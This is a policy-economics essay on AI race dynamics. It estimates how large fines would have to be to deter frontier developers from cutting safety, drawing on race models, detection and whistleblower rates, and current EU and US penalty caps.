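In his November essay, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wrote that they rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. If the race were about to end, the first column would be roughly right for two American rivals. If the end is years away, bigger gaps have time to open, and six weeks matter less. The same violation therefore becomes more valuable as the finish approaches, so a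 fine that was large enough one year could be too small the next.

A 90-day head start helps a company less if it is behind. With a typical gap of one year, a company that is a year behind gains about seven percentage points, compared with ten for a company that is level. With a typical gap of three months, a company a year behind gains about a tenth of a point, because it has almost no chance of winning with or without the head start.

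Economists found something similar in patent races, where companies compete to be first with an invention. Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), modelled two competitors who choose at each stage how hard to work. The one in front works harder than the one behind, and both work harder as the gap closes. Effort costs money, so they must believe that each extra bit of effort adds more to their chances of winning when the race is close.

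### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how much a team adds to its chance of winning by cutting safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

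If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε adds about ε / μ to a team's chance of winning, where μ is how much capability matters relative to cutting safety. When μ is 1, a cut of 0.1 adds about 10 percentage points. When μ is 4, the same cut adds only about 2.5.

How much safety the teams give up depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which runs from 0, for teams that do not mind who wins, to 1, for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Investors who own shares in several developers would presumably lower enmity. When enmity and μ are both 1, two teams each settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams each settle on 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five.

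How close the race is matters most when all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up would no longer gain by undercutting it. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team ahead by 0.5 can keep a safety level of 0.5, while a team ahead by 0.1 has to drop to 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk of disaster in their model was lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Frontier developers publish scores on the same tests within weeks of each other, so they are closer to the riskier case, in which teams know one another's capabilities. The model's exact percentages mean little, because it assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that luck plays no part in who wins.

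### A race in many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds between AI developers. The first developer to complete W steps reaches what the paper calls AI supremacy and wins a prize, B. In every round, the developers also share a smaller benefit, b, the income from the AI products they sell. A developer that takes safety precautions bears a cost, c, and completes one step per round. One that skips them avoids this cost and moves s times as fast.

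The careless developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and in each round it also risks being caught and losing that round's benefit.

Han and colleagues mostly use a prize (B) of 10,000, a benefit (b) of 4 per round, a cost of 1, and a speed of 1.5 for careless developers. If the race takes 100 steps (W), a careful developer needs 100 rounds and a careless one 67. The prize is then worth 100 per round to the careful developer, far more than the benefit of 4. This is the early regime, where the finish is near and B / W is much larger than b. In the late regime, the finish is so distant that B / W is much smaller than b. Over a million steps, for example, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round.

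In the model, 100 developers then meet in pairs and copy whoever does better. Without the small terms, a developer in the early regime earns the following per round.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Is careless | 150 × (1 − risk of disaster) | 75 × (1 − risk of disaster) |

At a risk of 0.6, a developer with a careful rival earns 60 by being careless and 50 by being careful. With a careless rival, it earns 30 by being careless and nothing by being careful. Each developer does better by being careless whatever the other does, but both would earn 50 instead of 30 if both were careful.

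Two risk thresholds follow from this table. Two careless developers do worse than two careful ones if 75 × (1 − risk) is less than 50, which requires a risk above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. But care spreads only if a developer also earns more by being careful when it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer then earns 25 on average and a careless one earns 112.5 × (1 − risk), so the risk has to exceed 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, carelessness spreads even though developers would all do better if they were all careful, and this is where Han and colleagues think regulation is needed. Above 0.78, fear of disaster is enough to make developers careful without regulation.

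With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a single careless developer can beat all the careful ones.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk is below 0.33, but a government should be wary of that advice because they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone outside the race. They do consider disasters that also hurt rivals, but these leave both thresholds unchanged in the early regime. The model probably also exaggerates the temptation to be careless, because it assumes that a faster developer always wins. Being careless against a careful rival therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so d is 50 points. Any element of luck would reduce it.

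### Why losing product income hardly deters

In the early regime, being found out barely affects the result. A careless developer facing a careful one finishes in 67 rounds, collects the prize of 10,000 and earns up to 2.4 per round from its products, or up to 160 in all. It loses 80 if it is found out in half of the rounds and 160, or 1.6% of the prize, if it is found out in every round, but it still wins. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule under which a developer that is found out also loses its product income in later rounds. This changed nothing in the early regime, because the penalty does not reduce the prize.

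Judging by its own figures, Anthropic seems to be in an early regime, if its managers believe the prize is worth $6 trillion. Spread over a five-year race, that prize comes to $300 billion a quarter, while the company's revenue in its latest quarter was about $17 billion. Losing a full quarter's revenue would cost it less than a tenth of what it would gain from a violation that raised its chance of winning by five percentage points. The race would have to last almost 90 years before the prize per quarter fell to the company's current quarterly revenue.

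Monitoring works in the late regime because product income is then most of what a developer has to lose. Under Han and colleagues' formulas and usual numbers, without monitoring, a developer that always takes precautions outcompetes a careless one only if the risk of disaster is above about 0.64. If others catch the careless developer in half of the rounds, the cautious one outcompetes it at any level of risk. A regulator who expects a long race could therefore think a penalty on sales is enough, when developers who expect to finish soon would hardly notice it.

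### Taking away the head start

If breaking the rules makes a developer faster, an authority could slow it down instead of fining it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added this to their model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. A careful developer can slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but this slows the careful developer too. Or it can help a careful rival go faster, losing a similar amount of speed itself.

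Punishment works even when it is inefficient. If careful developers are willing to stop completely in order to stop a careless rival, careful development prevails throughout the zone between the two thresholds. With weaker punishment, it prevails in only part of that zone. But when the risk of disaster is low, punishment that is strong and barely slows the punisher also suppresses speed that would have benefited the developers. Rewards don't have that drawback, but they beat punishment only when they are large and speed up the rival much more than they slow the giver. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

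Like a fine, a delay imposed as a penalty has to be multiplied to make up for the violations that go unpunished. If a violation gains six weeks and the authorities punish one violation in ten, the delay has to be about 60 weeks. Unlike a $3 trillion fine, a 60-week delay is a penalty any developer can bear. But it has to start before the race ends, so it can't work if the authorities discover the violation too late.

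### How rivals and catastrophes change the sum

A rival's violations change d little. In the bell-curve example with a typical gap of one year, breaking the rule to gain a 90-day head start raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 60% if its rival obeys. If the rival has already taken the same head start, breaking the rule raises the company's chance from 40% to 50%, also a gain of ten points. If both companies break the rule, each has the same 50% chance as if both had obeyed, but either would have had only a 40% chance by obeying alone.

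The risk of catastrophe can reduce the gain. Suppose the invented company's violation also adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that destroys the company. Without that added risk, the company would be worth $310 billion on average after the violation, so the risk lowers its expected value by $3.1 billion. The gain falls from $10 billion to $6.9 billion, and the required fine falls from $100 billion to $69 billion. At about 3.2 points of added risk, the violation would no longer be profitable even without a fine.

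With a bigger prize, a company would accept far more danger. A company that has a 25% chance of winning $6 trillion, and would otherwise be worth nothing, is worth $1.5 trillion. A violation that adds five percentage points to that chance raises the company's value to $1.8 trillion. The $300 billion gain is a sixth of the new value, so shareholders would come out ahead as long as the violation added less than a one in six chance of ruin. This calculation leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else. Managers who expected to die in the catastrophe along with the public would presumably accept much less risk.

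Some managers may believe that breaking a rule makes a catastrophe less likely, because a less careful rival would otherwise win. If the invented company's managers thought that their violation lowered the risk by one point instead of raising it by one, the gain would be $13.1 billion and the required fine $131 billion. A related idea underlies Amodei's strategy and makes winning worth more to him. He argues in his November essay that a developer can pull the others towards better safety practices, especially if it is in the lead, although he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

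### Who would slow down if everyone did

Several people who run frontier developers said in 2026 that they wanted the whole field to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies first admit independent evaluators and then agree to limit the rate of progress, after which governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own, but Amodei said the second needed the whole industry. He thought a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

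These statements are good evidence that some developers would give up speed if all of them did, but weaker evidence of how those developers would behave under a rule. In Han and colleagues' table, at a disaster risk of 0.6, two rivals would both sign an agreement to be careful, because each earns 50 if both are careful and 30 if both are careless. Each would also break the agreement if it could, because being careless against a careful rival earns 60. At a risk of 0.7, that earns only 45, so each would keep the agreement for as long as it trusted the other. A fine would have to outweigh the whole gain from breaking the agreement in the first case, while proof that rivals are complying might be enough in the second. Neither Amodei nor Altman has said anything that would show which case applies to them.

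Anthropic has been fairly open about the disadvantage of acting first on safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, set out its June proposal for a collective pause, according to Quartz (2026). They also wanted the leading laboratories to be able to show that they had slowed, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not go beyond evaluators by itself. In the prospectus, the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

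Yet the company has since slowed down alone, at least a little. It has postponed the training of its next model and moved several dozen technical employees to safety and related work, and it is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If a six-week delay lowers the chance of winning a $6 trillion prize by five points, the latest delay cost Anthropic $300 billion, and its managers must think either that the safety work is worth that much or that d or V is much smaller.

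Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build the next one, but it wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference also suggests that Anthropic expects to lose something by waiting 60 days when its competitors don't, since otherwise it could already do so. Amodei describes the shorter wait as a first step, so the difference may have other reasons.

Investors' reaction offers a rough test of d. If they had thought that the six-week delay would lower Anthropic's chance of winning from 25% to 20%, and that the company would be worthless if it lost, the share price should have fallen by a fifth on the news. Instead it rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. That suggests a small d, but Tech Trenches gives two reasons for caution. MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, and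 the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Investors may also have hoped that a law would soon hold back Anthropic's rivals too.

Sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up anything. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and that its products kept appearing on time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning. A uniform slowdown suits a leader, because a company three months ahead when everyone stops is still three months ahead when everyone restarts. Altman's agreement is better evidence, since Karpf thought OpenAI was losing to Anthropic at the time.

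According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer that did this would give up product income without slowing its progress towards winning the race. In a short race the lost income would be small, and a regulator could learn almost nothing from it about how much the developer would pay to keep training.

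Governments have given developers little reason to expect that everyone will slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. An American fine would do nothing to a Chinese developer, so managers who fear losing to one would still count avoiding that loss as part of the gain from breaking an American rule.

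Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he fears authoritarian states, but also because he thinks that the benefits of AI are great and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer that trained when the rules forbade it would gain both an advantage over rivals and earlier access to the technology. A fine based on d × V alone would leave out the value the developer puts on that earlier access.

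## How likely a violator is to be caught and punished

The invented company's 10% chance of punishment, p, was only an assumption. A company pays for a violation only if the authorities detect it, prove it and then go through with the penalty, so

p = chance of detection × chance of proof × chance of a penalty,

where each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. If all three were 70%, p would be 34%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 49%.

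### From a yearly chance to p

A violation that escapes notice in its first year may still come to light in its second or third. If h is the chance that the authorities detect it in any one year, the chance that they have detected it after T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

If the chance of detection is 15% a year, a violation has a 61% chance (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) of staying hidden for three years and a 39% chance of being detected. If the authorities then have a 50% chance of both proving the violation and penalising it, p is about 0.2. For a gain of $300 billion, as in the five-point example, the fine has to exceed $300 billion / 0.2, or $1.5 trillion. For the invented company, with its $10 billion gain, the fine would have to be $50 billion instead of $100 billion.

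| Yearly chance (h) | After one year | After three years | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

T counts only the years in which the authorities could still punish the company. American law gives the government five years from a violation to seek a civil fine, unless Congress sets a different limit. The race might end sooner. If it ended a year after the violation and nobody could make the winner pay, p would be 7.5% and the required fine would be $4 trillion.

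The formula assumes that every violator faces the same risk. If half of them could never be found and the other half faced a 30% chance of detection each year, the average chance in the first year would still be 15%. But after ten years, the authorities would have detected 49% of the violations instead of 80%.

### What cartels and frauds suggest

Nobody has measured h for violations of AI rules, most of which are new or still proposals. The best long records come from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In *Price Fixing*, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) studied conspiracies that US federal authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. They used the conspiracies' start dates and lifespans to fit a model in which new ones form at a steady rate and each has a constant chance of ending in any year. In such a model, a conspiracy with a 15% yearly chance of being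 caught lasts a little under seven years on average. They estimated that the yearly chance was at most 13% to 17%. In *Cartels*, Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal (2008) used a similar method on cases that the European Commission had punished since 1969 and estimated about 13%.

Both samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught and miss the best-hidden ones, so Bryant and Eckard treat their figure as a maximum. A cartel also has at least two members, and American and European authorities offer leniency to the first to confess. A developer that trains a model in secret has no partner to betray it, but its employees, chip suppliers or electricity company might notice. A yearly chance of 15% could therefore be too high for a small hidden project and too low for a large one.

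Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2024) estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They studied companies that had to hire new auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal. The new auditors had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists and investors were suspicious too. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them was fraud that would normally have stayed hidden. The estimate of a third is an upper limit, since the new auditors presumably missed some frauds.

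The one-third figure covers the whole life of a fraud, so it should be compared with the 39% above, not the yearly 15%. If a detected violation has an even chance of being proven and penalized, p is one in six and the required fine is $1.8 trillion. The study also suggests that scrutiny by motivated outsiders can roughly triple detection. But auditors have a legal right to see a company's accounts, and few outsiders have a comparable right to see a developer's training records.

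AI has one rough measurement of how often violations are detected, and it concerns smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents, or about 45%. The estimate is very uncertain, and if the true total was 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, less than a fifth has come to light. Much of the evidence also came from journalists, and a news report may not lead to a conviction.

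### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes a large building and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Such a site would fit in 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only about 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

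The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined violator might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity use is another clue, but a hidden site could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, within the range of some aircraft carriers' reactors. A government could generate that much power in secret much more easily than a company could.

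Chip sales offer another way to detect violators. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that further work could trace all but about a million. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the data centres in its database held 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026 (range 30% to 79%). The database relies mostly on public sources, concentrates on the United States and can miss sites below 100 megawatts, so a government with subpoenas and spies should be able to find more.

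A violator that uses few enough chips to hide has to train for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 calculations a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would pass 10^25 in six days but would need about 19 months to reach 10^27. If the yearly chance of detection were 15%, the 19-month run would have a 23% chance of being detected before it finished, and the six-day run would have almost none.

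Estimates of the chance of finding a whole covert project are rare. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes close to giving one in its plan for an agreement between the United States and China. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That is not the chance of catching a violator, who would use the other 1.5%. With 20.2 million chips in existence, that leaves about 300,000, enough for thirty sites of 10,000. The group calculates that a project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If so, the gain from hiding it would be smaller, and investigators would have ten years to find it. If their chance of finding it were 15% each year, they would have about an 80% chance over the ten years.

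Research is much harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Few households own that much compute, but any university department might, and Scher calls that amount "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer usually has to test a promising algorithm on many more chips, which the authorities are more likely to notice.

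### What insiders can report

The people who work on a secret project know about it, however small it is. If each of N people has a yearly chance w of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − w)^N. If w is one in a thousand, a project with 10 people has a 1% yearly chance of exposure, one with 100 people about 10%, and one with 1,000 people 63%. A project with about 160 people would match the cartel rate of 15%.

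Paying whistleblowers could raise w. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 17% of the frauds in its sample of large American companies, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator, exposed 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. The SEC now also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

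Even the smallest share of a fine this large would be enormous. A 10% reward from a $50 billion fine on the invented company would be $5 billion. An employee with $6 million of its shares would lose $1 million, because the fine would take a sixth of the company's value. Money would hardly stop the employee from reporting the company, but they might still fear prosecution or losing their career, or believe that the company ought to win. Scher suggests anonymous channels and, for people in other countries, asylum that covers their families. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with notes, argue that researchers on a secret project may be afraid of what they are building.

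AI could also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. If AI systems do most of the research, a project that needs 160 people today may need 10, and in the example its yearly chance of exposure would fall from 15% to 1%. But Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Inspectors can find violations without anyone choosing to report them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar auditors for AI companies. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, a voluntary version of this arrangement. They can see far more than a satellite can, but a company that invites them can also set the terms, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

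### Proving it and collecting the fine

Violations of some rules are much easier to prove than violations of others. If the law banned training runs above a certain size, the chips' activity logs might be enough to prove a violation. If it barred a company for 90 days from using a new model to build its successor, the company could say that its engineers had used the model for ordinary programming, and a court would have to decide which code counted as work on the successor.

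Evidence can also be too sensitive to use. A War on the Rocks article on verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China argues that each additional check may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves room for doubt. A domestic regulator would face a milder version of this problem, because it could show a judge a company's code in private. But a tip from a spy might be useless in court if using it would expose the spy.

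The size of the fine also affects the last two stages if courts are as reluctant to impose extreme punishments as Becker feared. If the authorities have a 39% chance of detecting a violation and a 50% chance of then imposing a $500 billion fine, the expected penalty is about $98 billion. Tripling the fine to $1.5 trillion would lower the expected penalty to about $88 billion if courts and politicians balked so often that the chance of imposing it fell to 15%.

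Cases also take years. If the company paid five years after the violation and its investors wanted a 15% yearly return, each dollar of the fine would count for about 50 cents when managers decided whether to commit the violation. The $1.5 trillion fine would have to be about $3 trillion to have the same effect as one paid immediately.

### Three violations and their fines

In nuclear inspections, the chance of catching a violator depends heavily on whether inspectors know about the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of enough declared material for a bomb. But inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991 because much of it was at undeclared sites (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025).

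The table applies the same distinction to AI. The declared data centre has resident inspectors who meet the IAEA's target and keep good records, which make proof easier. For the hidden data centre, the table uses the cartel rate over three years. The small research project has a 2% chance of detection each year for three years, and a one in three chance of proof and penalty after that. Apart from the 90% and the 15%, the inputs are guesses.

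| Violation | Detection | Proof and penalty | p | Required fine for a $300 billion gain | Required fine for a $10 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a declared data centre | 90% | 70% | 63% | $480 billion | $16 billion |
| In a hidden data centre | 39% | 50% | 20% | $1.5 trillion | $50 billion |
| Small-scale research | 6% | 33% | 2% | $15 trillion | $500 billion |

A single algorithm would also probably be worth less than a hidden training run. If it added half a percentage point to the chance of winning a $6 trillion prize, the gain would be $30 billion and the required fine would be $1.5 trillion, the same as for the hidden data centre.

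For research, the formula may also overstate the fine needed, because people obey laws for reasons other than the expected penalty. Scher's guess, which he calls speculative, is that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. That would depend on investors leaving the field and researchers not wanting to be criminals, and neither requires a high chance of being caught. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could also interview many of them. But a company would need only a few of these people to work on a secret algorithm that it believed would win it the race.

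Declaring a data centre lowers the required fine by about two thirds in the table, but a developer that expects inspectors at its main site could move its forbidden work somewhere smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider finding hidden chips the part of enforcement most likely to fail. They expect that governments can control declared sites by watching each chip and, if necessary, cutting the power.

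### When larger violations are easier to find

If the chance of being caught rises with the size of the violation, no single fine is right for every size. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* models this for companies that train on a rival's outputs. The more text a competitor copies, the more likely the regulator is to catch it. If caught, the competitor pays a penalty and has to leave the market. A finite penalty can still stop the copying, but it has to be large enough to deter even the smallest amount.

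In one special case, the penalty must be at least the revenue from selling to the entire market at the original developer's price, divided by the chance of catching a competitor that copied a single token (a fragment of a word). If that revenue were $1 billion and the chance one in a million, the penalty would have to be at least $1 quadrillion, which is more than eight times world output and more than any company could pay. A regulator that tolerates some copying can use a much smaller penalty. Under one plausible assumption about how the chance of detection rises with the amount copied, doubling the tolerated amount halves the penalty.

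A limit on the size of training runs works the same way. If small experiments are legal, the fine only has to outweigh the gains from runs above the limit, where the chips and staff involved leave more evidence. The disadvantage is that companies can still do useful research below the limit.

Violators may also split a large violation into small ones. Suppose a company divides the $300 billion violation into ten parts worth $30 billion each. If the chance of punishment for each part is 2%, a tenth of the original 20%, the required fine for each part is still $1.5 trillion. If the chance is only 1%, the required fine doubles to $3 trillion. Splitting therefore helps the violator when the chance of punishment falls faster than the gain, which is likely if each part is small enough to hide from satellites. According to Anthropic's reports, companies that copied its models through distillation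 often split their requests in a similar way, spreading them over thousands of accounts.

All of these probabilities depend on how hard somebody looks for violations. In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova and colleagues consider a market in which governments license private regulators to check AI companies. They find that paying a regulator only when it catches a violation can fail as an incentive. AI companies learn how much effort the regulators are making and behave well when it is high. The regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better detection, so the companies can cheat again.

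Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss a violation they should have caught. A regulator is then paid even in a year without violations, but still has a reason to look for them. The threat works only if missed violations eventually come to light, so it should be effective at a declared data centre, where other inspectors can recheck the records. It would do little about hidden research on eight chips unless someone involved reports it.

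## Fines tied to revenue, and how far short they fall

If a developer hid the five-point violation in an undeclared data centre, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 trillion for the expected loss to outweigh the expected gain. Current laws on AI developers allow fines of a few million dollars or a percentage of the company's annual revenue ("turnover" in European law).

### What the laws allow

The highest maximum fine in the European Union's AI Act is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, for practices that the Act bans outright, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded*. Frontier developers mostly fall under Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The maximum there is 3% of the previous year's turnover or €15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, which includes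 amendments up to 27 July 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains that the Act's percentages apply to the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a fine over Google's models could be based partly on Alphabet's advertising revenue.

Two older EU laws also tie their maximum fines to a percentage of revenue. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the Digital Markets Act covers the largest online platforms, including those of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

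Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three cap fines at fixed dollar amounts. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 0538*) allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

| Law | Maximum fine | Breaches covered |
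|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | 7% of turnover or €35 million | Using AI in banned ways, such as social scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | 3% or €15 million | Most other duties, such as those for high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | 1% or €7.5 million | Giving the authorities wrong or misleading information |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% or €15 million | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including refusing the Commission access to a model |
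| GDPR | 4% or €20 million | Unlawful use of personal data |
| Digital Markets Act | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences | Unfair treatment of users and competitors by the largest platforms |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish safety documents, making false statements about risk, not reporting incidents, or breaking the developer's own safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | The same as California |
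| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | The same as California, plus skipping the yearly independent audit |

None of these laws limits how fast or how much a developer trains. The state laws come closest, because they require a developer to follow its own published safety framework. If a developer wrote a 14-day wait into its framework and then started training early, California could fine it up to $1 million. But the developer could remove the wait from the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine one that refuses, but these powers affect sales rather than training.

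Legislators have tended to lower the caps. A California Legislature committee analysis lists a cut in SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York made a similar cut after passing its law, lowering its two caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied fines to the cost of compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximums as 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. Such a fine grows with the size of the training run, which is closer than last year's sales to what a regulator wants to control. It would still have been thousands of times too small to deter the five-point violation.

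Several proposals in Washington would stop a dangerous model instead of relying on fines. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under this bill, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable near-term risk of a catastrophe, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Starting a training run too early would not meet that test by itself.

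Other proposals work through lawsuits or general safety duties. On 7 October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports on a risk-management bill by three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner. Crowell & Moring mention bipartisan interest in a ban on superintelligence, which would really limit the race and would need a correspondingly large penalty.

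Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the president is a Republican, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than the federal government. If they do, and copy existing state laws, the next fines will also be in the low millions. Governments have not agreed on any international limit on AI development, so no treaty sets a fine either.

### The shortfall in dollars

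Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express. A fine of 3% of that would be about $138 million, and the required fine is nearly 11,000 times as large. Anthropic could pay the $138 million with about a thousandth of the cash it had in October.

Revenue in 2026 will be much higher. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half and about $17 billion in the third quarter, so it will reach about $50 billion this year even if the fourth quarter only matches the third. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, although it has since missed its target. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, and Alphabet's was a little over $400 billion.

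The table assumes that all three companies value winning at $6 trillion and gain five percentage points from the violation, so the required fine is $1.5 trillion for each.

| Revenue the fine is based on | 3% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% as a share of the required fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 ($4.59 billion) | $0.14 billion | $0.46 billion | $0.92 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.3% |
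| OpenAI, 2025 (about $13 billion) | $0.39 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.6 billion | $13 billion | 0.9% |
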